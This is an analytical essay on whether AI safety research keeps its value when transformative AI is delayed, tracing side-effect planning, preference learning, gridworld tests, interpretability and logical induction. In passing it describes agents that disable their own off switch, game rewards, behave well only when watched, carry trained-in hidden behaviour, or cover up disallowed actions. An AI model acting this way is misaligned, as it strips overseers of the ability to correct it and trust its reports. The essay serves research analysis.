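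In 1972, Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research, and it published his report the next year. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) gave the council what it regarded as an outsider's view of a field concentrated at Edinburgh and Sussex. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), Lighthill praised factory automation and computer work that helped psychology and neurology, but was much more dismissive of AI research for its own sake. The historian Jon Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had steered Lighthill before he began. British ministers ended support for AI in all but two universities, and funding did not return until the 1980s.

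People stopped expecting human-level AI, and so had no reason to worry about controlling it. This explains the neglect of Wiener and Good better than the funding cuts do, since nobody was paying for AI safety research before 1973 and there was nothing to cut. Funding also continued in some places. Muehlhauser cites the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who remembered 1975 to 1985 as boom years. The people who still had funding were building narrow systems that nobody could imagine taking over.

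The warnings had also been easy to find. Wiener published his in *Science* and repeated it in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, where he blamed the danger on intellectual laziness. But neither he nor Good left students working on the problem or a research programme others could join.

The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge revived Good's 1965 argument in a 1993 essay that popularised the idea of a technological "singularity". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began working full-time on how to control such machines in about 2000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom featured Good's passage prominently in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called Good perhaps the first to set out the essentials. No part of the argument had gone out of date by then, because it does not depend on how the machine works.

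Wiener's case is more doubtful. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* shows that Wiener's passages on literal-minded magic closely match Yudkowsky's much later writing on wishes, but not that Yudkowsky drew on them. If Yudkowsky reached the same point independently, Wiener's essay was redundant rather than outdated. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, quoted Wiener's warning about the purposes we give machines in *Human Compatible* (2019), 59 years after the essay appeared. Wiener's eminence as a mathematician lent the argument some respectability, which probably mattered more to Russell's readers than the argument's age.

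So the problem statement survived a wait of three to six decades, but there was no method or group of people that could have survived with it. This gives planners in 2026 some reason to expect that general arguments, which are already in print, will keep their value. It provides almost no evidence about other kinds of work.

### Weld and Etzioni: a method for one kind of machine

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, were building "softbots", programs that carried out errands on a computer by issuing commands. In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), they imagined telling a softbot to get disk use below 90%. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. The paper takes its title from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not harm a human being, and describes a method for getting a planning program to follow a similar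 rule.

A planner of that period took a list of facts about the world and a list of actions with their effects, then searched for a sequence of actions that would achieve the goal. Weld and Etzioni added two kinds of instruction, which they called dont-disturb and restore.

Dont-disturb requires every instance of a condition that is true before the plan starts to remain true after each action. The planner therefore must not create new violations, but it does not have to fix old ones. If a private file was already readable by everyone when the user gave the command, the softbot could leave it that way. Dont-disturb rules can never contradict one another, because doing nothing satisfies all of them.

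Restore is weaker than dont-disturb. It requires only that the condition be true again when the plan ends, and it does not apply if the goal requires otherwise. For instance, a softbot can unpack a compressed file to search it, as long as it compresses the file again afterwards. The order of priority is strict, with dont-disturb first, then the user's command, then restore.

To enforce dont-disturb, the planner checked every action before adding it to a plan. If an effect of the action threatened a protected condition, there were four ways to respond:

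- *Disavow:* accept the action if the supposedly harmful effect was already true at the start.
- *Confront:* if the effect happens only in certain circumstances, plan to make sure those circumstances don't arise.
- *Evade:* make something else true so that the effect no longer breaks the rule.
- *Refuse:* drop the action and look for another way.

Suppose the rule is that every file must still exist or have a copy on tape, and the planner considers deleting a paper. It can back the paper up first, which evades the problem, or refuse to delete it. It can't disavow the deletion, because the paper exists, or confront it, because deletion always removes the file. Each check takes little time, which grows with the number of effects times the length of the rule.

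For restore, the planner first found a safe way to reach the goal and then added tidying-up goals. If wiping the counter put crumbs on the floor, it would plan to sweep them up or catch them as they fell. Weld and Etzioni noted that the planner might choose a method that left a permanent mess when another would have left none, because it added the tidying-up goals only after choosing a method.

In "The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)", Weld and Etzioni acknowledged the larger limits of their approach. The planner needed complete information about the relevant parts of the world, nothing could change except through the planner's own actions, and every action had to have fully predictable results. Someone also had to list everything worth protecting. Weld and Etzioni expected others to improve on their work.

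Few researchers took up the call for two decades, though an edited volume on safety in multi-agent systems reprinted the 1994 paper, *The First Law of Robotics*, in 2009 (Weld and Etzioni 2009). Interest in the problem revived in 2016, when Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues listed "avoiding negative side effects" among five research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their example was a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase in its way. The 1994 paper had illustrated the same problem with a pothole-filling robot that leaves its steamroller on the highway.

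When researchers returned to the problem of side effects, they did not reuse Weld and Etzioni's method. By 2016 the popular agents used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, often from raw images, to collect reward. Such an agent has no list of facts to protect and no written effects to check. It also has to avoid damage that the user never thought to mention, such as breaking a vase. Researchers therefore looked for a general measure of disruption to subtract from the reward. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues (2018) penalised an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2019) penalised it for changing its own ability to pursue a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Both methods require designers to set a weight that trades disruption off against the task, whereas Weld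 and Etzioni used a fixed ranking.

Some of the old difficulties carried over. Every measure of side effects needs a reference point, and Weld and Etzioni had chosen the state of the world when the user gives the command. Krakovna and colleagues showed that when other things can also change, this choice may lead the agent to try to stop people or natural events from altering anything. Weld and Etzioni had worried about a version of this, in which a softbot told to clean up after others might tidy away work that someone was still doing, but their main method assumed the problem did not arise. The later researchers solved part of it by comparing the outcome with what would have happened had the agent done nothing.

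The closest thing to a revival of the method came in 2022, 28 years after the original, in a small part of the field. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Toryn Klassen and colleagues, returned to planners with explicit facts and actions, and defined side effects by what a plan does to other agents' ability to reach their goals. Etzioni had revisited Asimov in 2017, but the laws he proposed, summarised in Robohub's *Isaac Asimov's 3 laws of AI updated*, covered disclosure, privacy and legal responsibility and left out planning algorithms.

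The problem statement lasted the 22 years until it mattered to many people, but the method lasted only where its paradigm did. This is what one would expect if safety work loses its value mainly because paradigms change, rather than because time passes. However, language-model agents now run commands on people's computers, so the example of the deleted files describes a current product far better than anything on sale in 1994. Developers mostly train these agents on human preferences instead of giving them logical rules, but many commands have known effects, and a separate program could check for a backup before letting an agent delete anything. The method looked obsolete in 2016, but it could still have some use as a filter around a kind of system it wasn't designed for, though I wouldn't count on it.

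### Driverless cars: rules that found other uses

Moravec reports that in October 1995 a Carnegie Mellon University vehicle crossed the United States from Washington to San Diego, driving itself more than 95% of the time. Automating the remaining driving took another quarter of a century. In the mid-2010s several carmakers promised fully driverless cars for about 2020, and Ford named 2021. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* complains that Elon Musk promised full autonomy within about a year almost every year from 2015 to 2025. Measured from the promises of the 2010s, the delay is only about five years, well short of a late arrival as defined here. But regulators and engineers had prepared for the promised date, so the case shows what happens to rules and standards when a technology arrives later than promised.

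In 2014, California began requiring companies that tested self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision and every "disengagement", when a human had to take over from the software. The collision reports have stayed useful, but the disengagement counts proved unreliable because a company could improve its figure by choosing easier roads or telling its drivers to intervene less. The counts also mean little once a car has no driver. In 2025 the state proposed replacing them with reports on system failures.

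ISO 21448 is a safety standard for harm that occurs when nothing has broken. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry in Florida after the system failed to pick out the lorry's white side against a bright sky. The camera and computer were working, but the design was not good enough for that scene. Under the standard, engineers look for such scenes, test them and keep searching for ones they have missed. The first version, in 2019, was mainly for driver assistance, where a person stays responsible for the car. The full edition of 2022 extended it to all levels of automation. Engineers could therefore use the work on cars already on sale while driverless cars were delayed.

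UL 4600, a safety standard published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It calls for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use. It does not prescribe sensors or software, so a change from hand-written driving rules to large neural networks does not make it obsolete. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon, who led the drafting, had worked on the safety of automated vehicles since the 1990s, and his expertise had stayed useful through several generations of the technology. Aurora, which started running driverless lorries in Texas in 2025, built its safety case partly on UL 4600.

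Crash reporting had the quickest effect. In June 2021 the US road safety regulator ordered companies to report crashes involving driver assistance or full automation. Driver assistance was on far more cars, so it accounted for most of the early cases. The regulator's investigation of Autopilot led Tesla to recall about two million vehicles in December 2023. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, the company left the dragging out of its first reports under the same order and later paid a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

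In 2026 robotaxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, and the crash reports are the main public evidence on how safely they drive. Waymo's researchers use them to compare its cars with human drivers. In June 2025 the regulator narrowed the reporting rule, which no longer covers some less serious driver-assistance crashes. American developers have generally followed the two standards by choice, so how much the standards constrain them depends on customers, insurers and courts.

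In this case the methods, some of the people and the reporting rule all survived over a period of about five years, largely because a weaker version of the technology was on the road throughout. Engineers kept applying the standards, regulators kept reading reports, and both learned what didn't work. In 1975 there was no such product to which Wiener's warning could be applied. If transformative AI is late but language models remain in wide use, today's safety rules will be more like the car standards than like Wiener's essay. They will lose that advantage if the models fall out of use.

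### The work nobody remembers

All these cases are easy to find because somebody eventually cared about them. Wiener was famous, Good had a quotable paragraph, and Etzioni became prominent in AI. A search for influential early work would miss a safety paper from 1975 that nobody cited again, and there is no list of such papers to count.

Muehlhauser had the same problem with forecasts. He studied a collection of 65 predictions, about 70% of which came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had assembled the collection, and one of the institute's founders belonged to the circle of futurists. Muehlhauser thought people from another network might have found quite different forecasts.

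Expert systems are a likely place to look for lost safety work. By 1988 the industry was worth billions of dollars, and companies relied on programs containing thousands of hand-written rules. Researchers wrote tools to check those rules for contradictions, gaps and circular reasoning. Hardly anyone working on language models uses these tools, although a few of the ideas probably survive in ordinary software testing. A fair estimate of how much safety work survives would start with everything published on AI safety in a year such as 1988 and trace what happened to each item, whether or not it is well known. Until somebody does that, the share of early work that survives a long delay is unknown, and it is almost certainly lower than these cases suggest.

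## Alignment methods built for one kind of AI system

Weld and Etzioni's planner could protect files because it had a written list of facts about the world, which most later systems lacked. Every alignment method depends on some feature of the systems its inventors worked with, and it stops working on new systems that lack that feature. Some methods need a reward function, a formula that scores what a system does. Others need a system that has already learned from a huge amount of human writing, or one that writes out its reasoning in words people can follow. Still others need access to a system's activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs.

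The parts of an alignment method lose value at very different rates. The fitted artefacts, such as a trained network, a set of labels or a test score, are made by applying the method to one particular system and usually go out of date with the next model. The procedure, which is the sequence of steps for dealing with the problem, can last as long as systems keep the feature it needs. The problem statement describes what could go wrong, and it lasts as long as systems can still fail in that way. A single depreciation rate for research on language models, like the 4–16% a year that follows from Cook and Corlouer's guesses, averages over all three parts.

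### Learning from human preferences

A reward function for scrambling an egg is hard to write because the programmer would have to score the egg from a robot's sensor readings. With a rough formula, the robot might get a high score without making anything edible. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by having people compare examples of behaviour. Their method suits tasks where people can recognise good work but can't define or demonstrate it.

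Three processes ran at the same time. An agent acted in a simulated robot body or an Atari game, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to collect more of the reward predicted by a second neural network, the reward model. Contractors watched pairs of one- or two-second clips of the agent and picked the better clip, called the pair a tie or skipped it. The reward model learned from those choices to predict how much reward the agent should get at each moment.

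To fit the reward model, they assumed that a person's choice depends on the total predicted reward in each clip:

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

Here R₁ is the sum of the predicted rewards over clip 1, and R₂ is the same sum for clip 2. If the totals are 2 and 1, clip 1 has a predicted 73% chance of being chosen. Chess ratings turn a gap in points into a chance of winning in a similar way. Training then reduces a penalty, −log P, where P is the predicted chance of the clip that the person chose. The penalty is 0.31 if they chose clip 1 and 1.31 if they chose clip 2, so a surprising choice changes the reward model more. The full system averaged several reward models and assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since even careful people make mistakes.

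With 700 human comparisons, Christiano and colleagues' method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks, although the agent never saw the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function. The contractors took three to five seconds over each comparison and judged less than 1% of what the agents did. Other groups had already trained agents from human comparisons on much simpler tasks, so Christiano and colleagues mainly scaled the approach up. Somebody else would probably have done the same within a few years, so they can take only limited credit for anything that happened much later.

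The procedure moved to language models a little over two years later. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to compare pieces of text from GPT-2, an early language model, and fitted a reward model to their choices. They had to add something, because a language model trained too hard on predicted reward drifts into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. They therefore trained it to maximise

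predicted reward − β × log(π(text) / π₀(text))

where π₀ is the probability of the text under the original model, π is its probability under the new one, and β sets the price of moving away from the original. The simulated robots of 2017 had no original worth staying close to, since they started out knowing nothing. So when the procedure moved to language models, it came to depend on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of human text.

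In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used comparisons from about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it that November. The technique had been tried out on Atari games five years earlier, and it became part of a mass-market product largely because customers liked the results.

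Developers have since replaced most of the pieces. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used a language model with a list of written principles to make the comparisons about harmlessness, while people still judged helpfulness. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) removed the separate reward model. It kept the 2017 formula but set R equal to β × log(π/π₀), so each comparison adjusts the language model directly. For mathematics and programming, developers increasingly use automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek mostly used such checks to train the reasoning of its R1 model, released in January 2025. It avoided learned reward models for reasoning because R1 might exploit their errors, but still used them for general helpfulness.

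The leading companies publish little about how they train their 2026 models, so it is unclear how much they still rely on human comparisons. The reward models of 2017, which could score a backflip or a game of Pong, are now useless. But the problem they addressed remains, as does the danger that a system will exploit mistakes in its reward. Christiano and colleagues had already run into this danger, and found that collecting new comparisons throughout training helped prevent it.

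The assumption most likely to fail next is that the judge can recognise good work. A contractor needed a few seconds to judge a two-second clip, but nobody can judge a day's work by a software agent that quickly. When the work is better than the judge's own, more time may not help. This limit depends little on language models, so it would probably also apply to whatever replaced them.

### The grid worlds of 2017

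Three of the same researchers also worked on *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small environments that test agents for eight safety problems. Each environment is a grid of at most 10 by 10 squares, in which an agent moves up, down, left or right. In several of them, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one for every step. The agent learns from this visible reward. A second score, called the performance function, is hidden from the agent and measures what the designers wanted.

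In the off-switch environment, the reward and the performance function favour different routes. The direct route to the goal takes eight steps and earns 42 points if the agent isn't interrupted. But it crosses a square with a 50% chance of freezing the agent in place, and a frozen agent loses a point per step until the episode ends at step 100. On average, the direct route earns about −29. A detour of four extra steps takes the agent over a button that disables the interruption, and always earns 38. An agent that maximises reward therefore learns to disable its own off switch. The performance function counts only the episodes without an interruption, and in those the direct route scores higher, 42 to 38.

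In another grid, the short route earns 45 points but pushes a box into a corner, where it can't be moved again, and incurs a hidden penalty of 10. A slightly longer route earns 43 and leaves the box movable. Leike and colleagues tested two recent reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, on the whole set. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but scored badly on the hidden performance measure. This was expected, since neither had a way to detect what the reward left out.

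The A2C and Rainbow scores in "AI Safety Gridworlds" can't be used to predict how a language model will behave, but the eight problems in the paper are still relevant. A developer in 2026 who lets an agent run commands on company servers has to worry about side effects and about whether people can interrupt it. Another of the problems, the absent supervisor, concerns an agent that behaves well only when someone is watching. The real-world example in 2017 was diesel cars that ran cleaner during emissions tests, and a current one is language models that recognise when they are being tested.

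Researchers still use the grids too, in adapted form. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents them to language models as text. The prompts include the grid, the agent's identity and the available moves, but leave out the aims, the scoring and the dangers, partly because a language model may have read about the tests during training, a problem that no agent had in 2017. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses five of the grids and pairs them with realistic jobs that involve the same dangers, including a database migration and a software deployment.

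The realistic versions are probably the better test of a language model. Leike and colleagues offered their grids as a minimal check, arguing that an algorithm that is unsafe in a simple world is unlikely to be safe in a complicated one. That was reasonable for agents that learned each grid by practice. But a language model might push the box into the corner because it is bad at reading maps made of letters, and still handle a database safely.

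The format also restricted what the tests could cover. Leike and colleagues left out interpretability and learning from human feedback because they were hard to turn into grids. Both became central to alignment research, so anyone who had assumed the eight grids covered the whole field would have missed much of it.

### Interpretability tools

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a neural network produces its answers. Around 2020, much of the most detailed work was on InceptionV1, a network that labels photographs. Researchers generated pictures that strongly activated a chosen neuron (a unit that outputs a single number), guessed what the neuron detected, and traced its connections. They found circuits, which are small groups of connected neurons with a recognisable function. One circuit detects cars by combining detectors for windows, wheels and bodywork.

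Chris Olah, who led much of this research, has compared a network's architecture to the machine that a computer program runs on, and its parameters to the program. Someone who can take apart programs for one machine has to learn new instructions for the next, but doesn't have to relearn everything. This is roughly what happened when researchers moved to transformers from about 2021. Their catalogue of car and curve detectors was no use for text, and generating an ideal input was much harder because words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can. But they could still trace connections and switch parts off to see what changed. They found new circuits, including one that finds an earlier appearance of the current word and copies whatever came after it.

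Neurons had been disappointing units to study, though, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts stores unrelated concepts in overlapping groups of neurons. Anthropic (2023) concluded in *Towards Monosemanticity* that neurons were the wrong unit to study, and used a sparse autoencoder to look for better ones.

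A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network. It takes the list of activations x from one layer of a model, turns it into a much longer list f that is nearly all zeros, and then rebuilds the original from f. In a common version, training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

where x̂ is the rebuilt list and λ sets how strongly to favour zeros. With luck, each entry of f stands for a single concept, such as Arabic script. The trained autoencoder fits one layer of one model, and someone has to train another for the next release.

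Sparse autoencoders had lost much of their standing by 2025, even though the AI paradigm had not changed. That year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which just compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. The team then deprioritized basic research on sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders on several other tasks, such as identifying poor-quality data.

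The interpretability researcher Sam Marks thought this was the wrong test. Marks argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not beat a probe at classifying prompts, so the failure was better evidence of where interpretability helps than of how well sparse autoencoders work. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision also rested on other failed applications, on known faults such as missing concepts, and on how contrived the few successes looked. Marks conceded that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts should change their views substantially. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which the team could measure progress.

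In the autumn of 2026, several researchers went back to studying individual neurons. One of them, Cammarata, had helped make the original case against doing so. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field, Cammarata included, had misread the early evidence, and that the last layer of InceptionV1 was hard to interpret because of ordinary flaws in the network's design. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements, and could then easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in that layer.

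Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that seem to mix several ideas are extending a single one. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself".

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar result at Anthropic by looking at what each neuron adds to a model's output. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of a newer Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. They also used AI agents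 to write a short description of each neuron. Using only that description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) partly challenges these results, which are only weeks old. It measures how many neurons 23 open models need for each piece of text if their error rises by at most the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models get larger, but the number needed rises about twentyfold. Single neurons could therefore be easy to understand while whole answers become harder to follow.

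It is also too early to dismiss sparse autoencoders. In practical tests in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Few of today's interpretability tools use neurons.

The return to neurons is encouraging for anyone planning for transformative AI to arrive late. A procedure that most of the field had given up on regained its value within about six years, once researchers had better tools, including AI agents that could run experiments on huge numbers of neurons. But InceptionV1 became readable as a side effect of design changes that engineers made to help deep layers learn. A later change could easily make networks harder to read again, particularly if nobody is checking.

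According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more weight on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and less on fully understanding how models work. This makes sense if transformative AI is close, because Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and researchers need to find out why. But most of what these investigations reveal will be about models that are no longer in use in 2051.

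### Whether the present paradigm is unusually safe

A paradigm that replaced language models might be harder to align. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, raises the possibility that the current paradigm is unusually safe. Models pretrained on human text learn a great deal about what people value, so developers can fairly easily teach them afterwards to act accordingly. An AI trained from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft would lack that understanding.

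In their 2017 preference experiments, Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task. The agents couldn't process text, so they needed hundreds or thousands of comparisons to learn what was in the description. A developer can give the description directly to a language model.

A paradigm without human text would break many current methods. Developers couldn't give the system written principles, and they would have no well-behaved original model to keep it close to. Its neurons might stand for things people have no words for, and it wouldn't reason in ordinary language. Developers may lose readable reasoning even if language models remain dominant. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that visible reasoning is becoming less useful for oversight. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better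 than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which Lindsey gives as a reason to inspect activations directly.

The argument is weakened by the fact that a system can understand human values without acting on them, just as fraudsters understand honesty. The models in the incidents Lindsey describes had all learned from human text, but that didn't prevent the incidents. Companies also increasingly train language models on automatically scored tasks, which is more like learning to play StarCraft than the training of 2022 was. If that stage of training keeps growing, language models could lose some of their advantage even without a new paradigm.

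Forethought treats the claim as one consideration among several, and still thinks the risk of AI takeover is probably lower if AI arrives later. That seems right for most kinds of delay. But after a long technical stall, the world might have twenty more years of safety research, much of which doesn't apply to the type of AI that is eventually built.

### The case that current work transfers

People who study today's models can reply that a replacement probably won't be so different. Human writing is the largest and most accessible record of what people know, so whoever builds the next paradigm will want to use it. The next systems may well be neural networks too, with activations to measure and parts to switch off. In that case, researchers who trace circuits in transformers should be able to adapt quickly, as those who moved to transformers from image models did.

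The neuron results give this some support. The LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, thinks at least some of them carry over to the leading companies' private models, perhaps until the norm shifts to fully recurrent designs, which repeatedly feed their internal state back into themselves.

Lessons about what goes wrong may apply to new kinds of AI better than the tools do. Anyone who trains any kind of AI system on a learned reward should expect it to exploit errors in that reward. People should rely on an elaborate method only after it beats a simple one, and this applies to the next kind of AI as much as it did to sparse autoencoders. Forethought also points out that work aimed at an early arrival builds a research community that could move on to other problems if transformative AI comes later. That is a good reason to fund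 such work, but the reason rests more on the value of the researchers than on their methods.

The record of successful transfer is short. Preference learning and circuit research have moved between kinds of neural network over less than ten years. The 1994 planning method had to carry over to more different systems over a longer time, and few people used it afterwards. The case for transfer is therefore strongest if language models stay in use throughout the delay.

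### Which methods have lasted best

Most of the problem statements have held up, so the main differences are in the procedures.

| Rank | Method | Problem statement | Procedure | Fitted artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning from human preferences | Still central | Became a product technique, with most parts since replaced | Reward models of 2017 are worthless |
| 2 | Tracing neurons and circuits | Still central | Moved to transformers, fell out of favour, then revived | Circuits from image models are little use for language models |
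| 3 | Grid-world tests | Still central | In small-scale use after translation into text | Scores of 2017 agents are worthless |
| 4 | Sparse autoencoders | Partly in doubt | Still in use, but a lower priority | Each one fits a single layer of a single model |

Preference learning ranks first because it needs only behaviour that a judge can compare and a way to adjust the system afterwards. Neuron research needs access to the inside of a network, and the network's parts must have recognisable jobs. The gridworlds would rank first if judged only on the problems they describe, but the tests themselves suited agents that hardly anyone now worries about. Sparse autoencoders rank last because superposition, the problem they were meant to solve, may have been a misdiagnosis. They could move up if superposition turns out to matter in larger models.

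Reading a model's visible reasoning is too new a method to include in the table. It would probably rank below everything there, because it depends on models writing out their reasoning, which they are already doing less.

A long delay could change the order. After twenty years of deliberate slowdown, neuron research might come first, because researchers would have had that time to study much the same kind of network. If progress stalled for technical reasons and a new paradigm followed, people would probably still compare examples of behaviour, but might have to restart almost all work that involves looking inside the system.

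## Theory and other research that needs decades

A method for controlling language models may be worthless once people stop using them. Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by working on theory that would apply to any capable reasoner, however it works inside. Others hope to raise a generation of people who are much more intelligent than today's researchers. Both projects could take decades, so they should benefit more than most alignment work if transformative AI arrives late. But the delay would also give AI systems time to do some of the same research.

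### Theory for any kind of AI

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, including when someone can predict its choice or run a copy of it. People rarely face these cases, but they would be common for software agents, because software is easy to copy.

Learning theory establishes what a learner can work out from a given amount of data. Much of it assumes that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers, which is unrealistic for an AI that is far smaller than the world. Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, drops that assumption. Roughly, the learner keeps a set of probability distributions and picks the action with the best worst case across the set.

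In formal verification, programmers write a precise specification and prove that their program meets it for every possible input. In 2009, an Australian team finished such a proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system, after about 20 person-years of work. Engineers have since run seL4 on an unmanned military helicopter. Nobody can prove a large AI system safe in this way, because nobody knows how to write "does no serious harm" as a mathematical specification.

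Theorists of logical uncertainty study how to reason under uncertainty about claims that already follow from what one knows. Their best-known result is logical induction.

### Logical induction

In ordinary probability theory, if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from basic arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly say 10%, even though this breaks the rule.

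Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. Each day the reasoner assigns a price between $0 and $1 to every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of proven sentences, and the reasoner tries to price sentences correctly long before the prover reaches them. Traders are programs that respond to each day's prices by buying and selling shares.

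These prices meet the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit them. A trader is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say that a trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A value or loss is possible if it occurs under some combination of true and false sentences that fits what the prover has shown so far.

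Suppose the reasoner prices "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for every large *n*. A trader could sell one share a day, pay out a dollar about one day in ten, and earn an average of 20 cents a day. It could do this forever, so the criterion rules those prices out. Unless an efficient program can predict the digits, the price has to settle near 10 cents. A price that swung between 40 and 60 cents forever would also fail, because a trader could keep buying low and selling high.

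The main theorem is that a computer program can meet this criterion. The program in the proof combines the traders into one "supertrader", including more of them each day, and sets prices at which the supertrader would not trade. Garrabrant and colleagues had collected 17 properties that a good reasoner might have, many of them from decades of earlier work. They designed the program to have only two of these, that a computer can run it and that traders can't exploit it, and ten others followed. This is good evidence that their definition is right or close to right.

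The criterion concerns only the prices and applies equally whether a neural network, a hand-written program or a committee of mathematicians sets them, so no new paradigm can make the theorem obsolete. But the theorem is of little use to engineers, because it only describes the long run. Changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether a reasoner meets the criterion, so one that produced nonsense for the first billion days could still qualify. The program is also far too slow to be practical, and it has no way to decide which sentences are worth thinking about. Garrabrant and colleagues call it a "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" account of logical uncertainty.

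### What builders have used

Ten years later, there is no public sign that any AI company has used logical induction to build or check a system, and the same seems true of infra-Bayesianism. Even if a theorem keeps its value for 25 years, it is worth little in practice if nobody can use it by then.

Concepts have been more useful than theorems. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, several of them connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that training might produce a system that has its own aims and behaves well during training only to stop anyone from changing them. Hubinger later moved to Anthropic and in 2024 led an experiment that deliberately gave language models hidden bad behaviour. Standard safety training often failed to remove it. The 2019 paper contained very little mathematics. It was useful because it gave experimenters something specific to look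 for once they had language models to test.

Formal verification is the clearest case of general theory that engineers use, and it succeeded because of ordinary software. Engineers needed reliable aircraft software and operating systems long before anyone built capable AI, so they improved the verification tools by using them on those products. There has never been a similar product on which to develop logical induction.

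### How MIRI turned away from theory

MIRI sponsored more of this theory than anyone else. According to Bourgon (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment in about 2003. It spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities interested in the problem, then in 2013 started Agent Foundations, the programme that produced logical induction.

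In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to a different programme, most of which it kept secret. It was looking for new foundations for building AI that people could align, ones that would not rely on gradient descent. Developers train all of today's leading models with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors.

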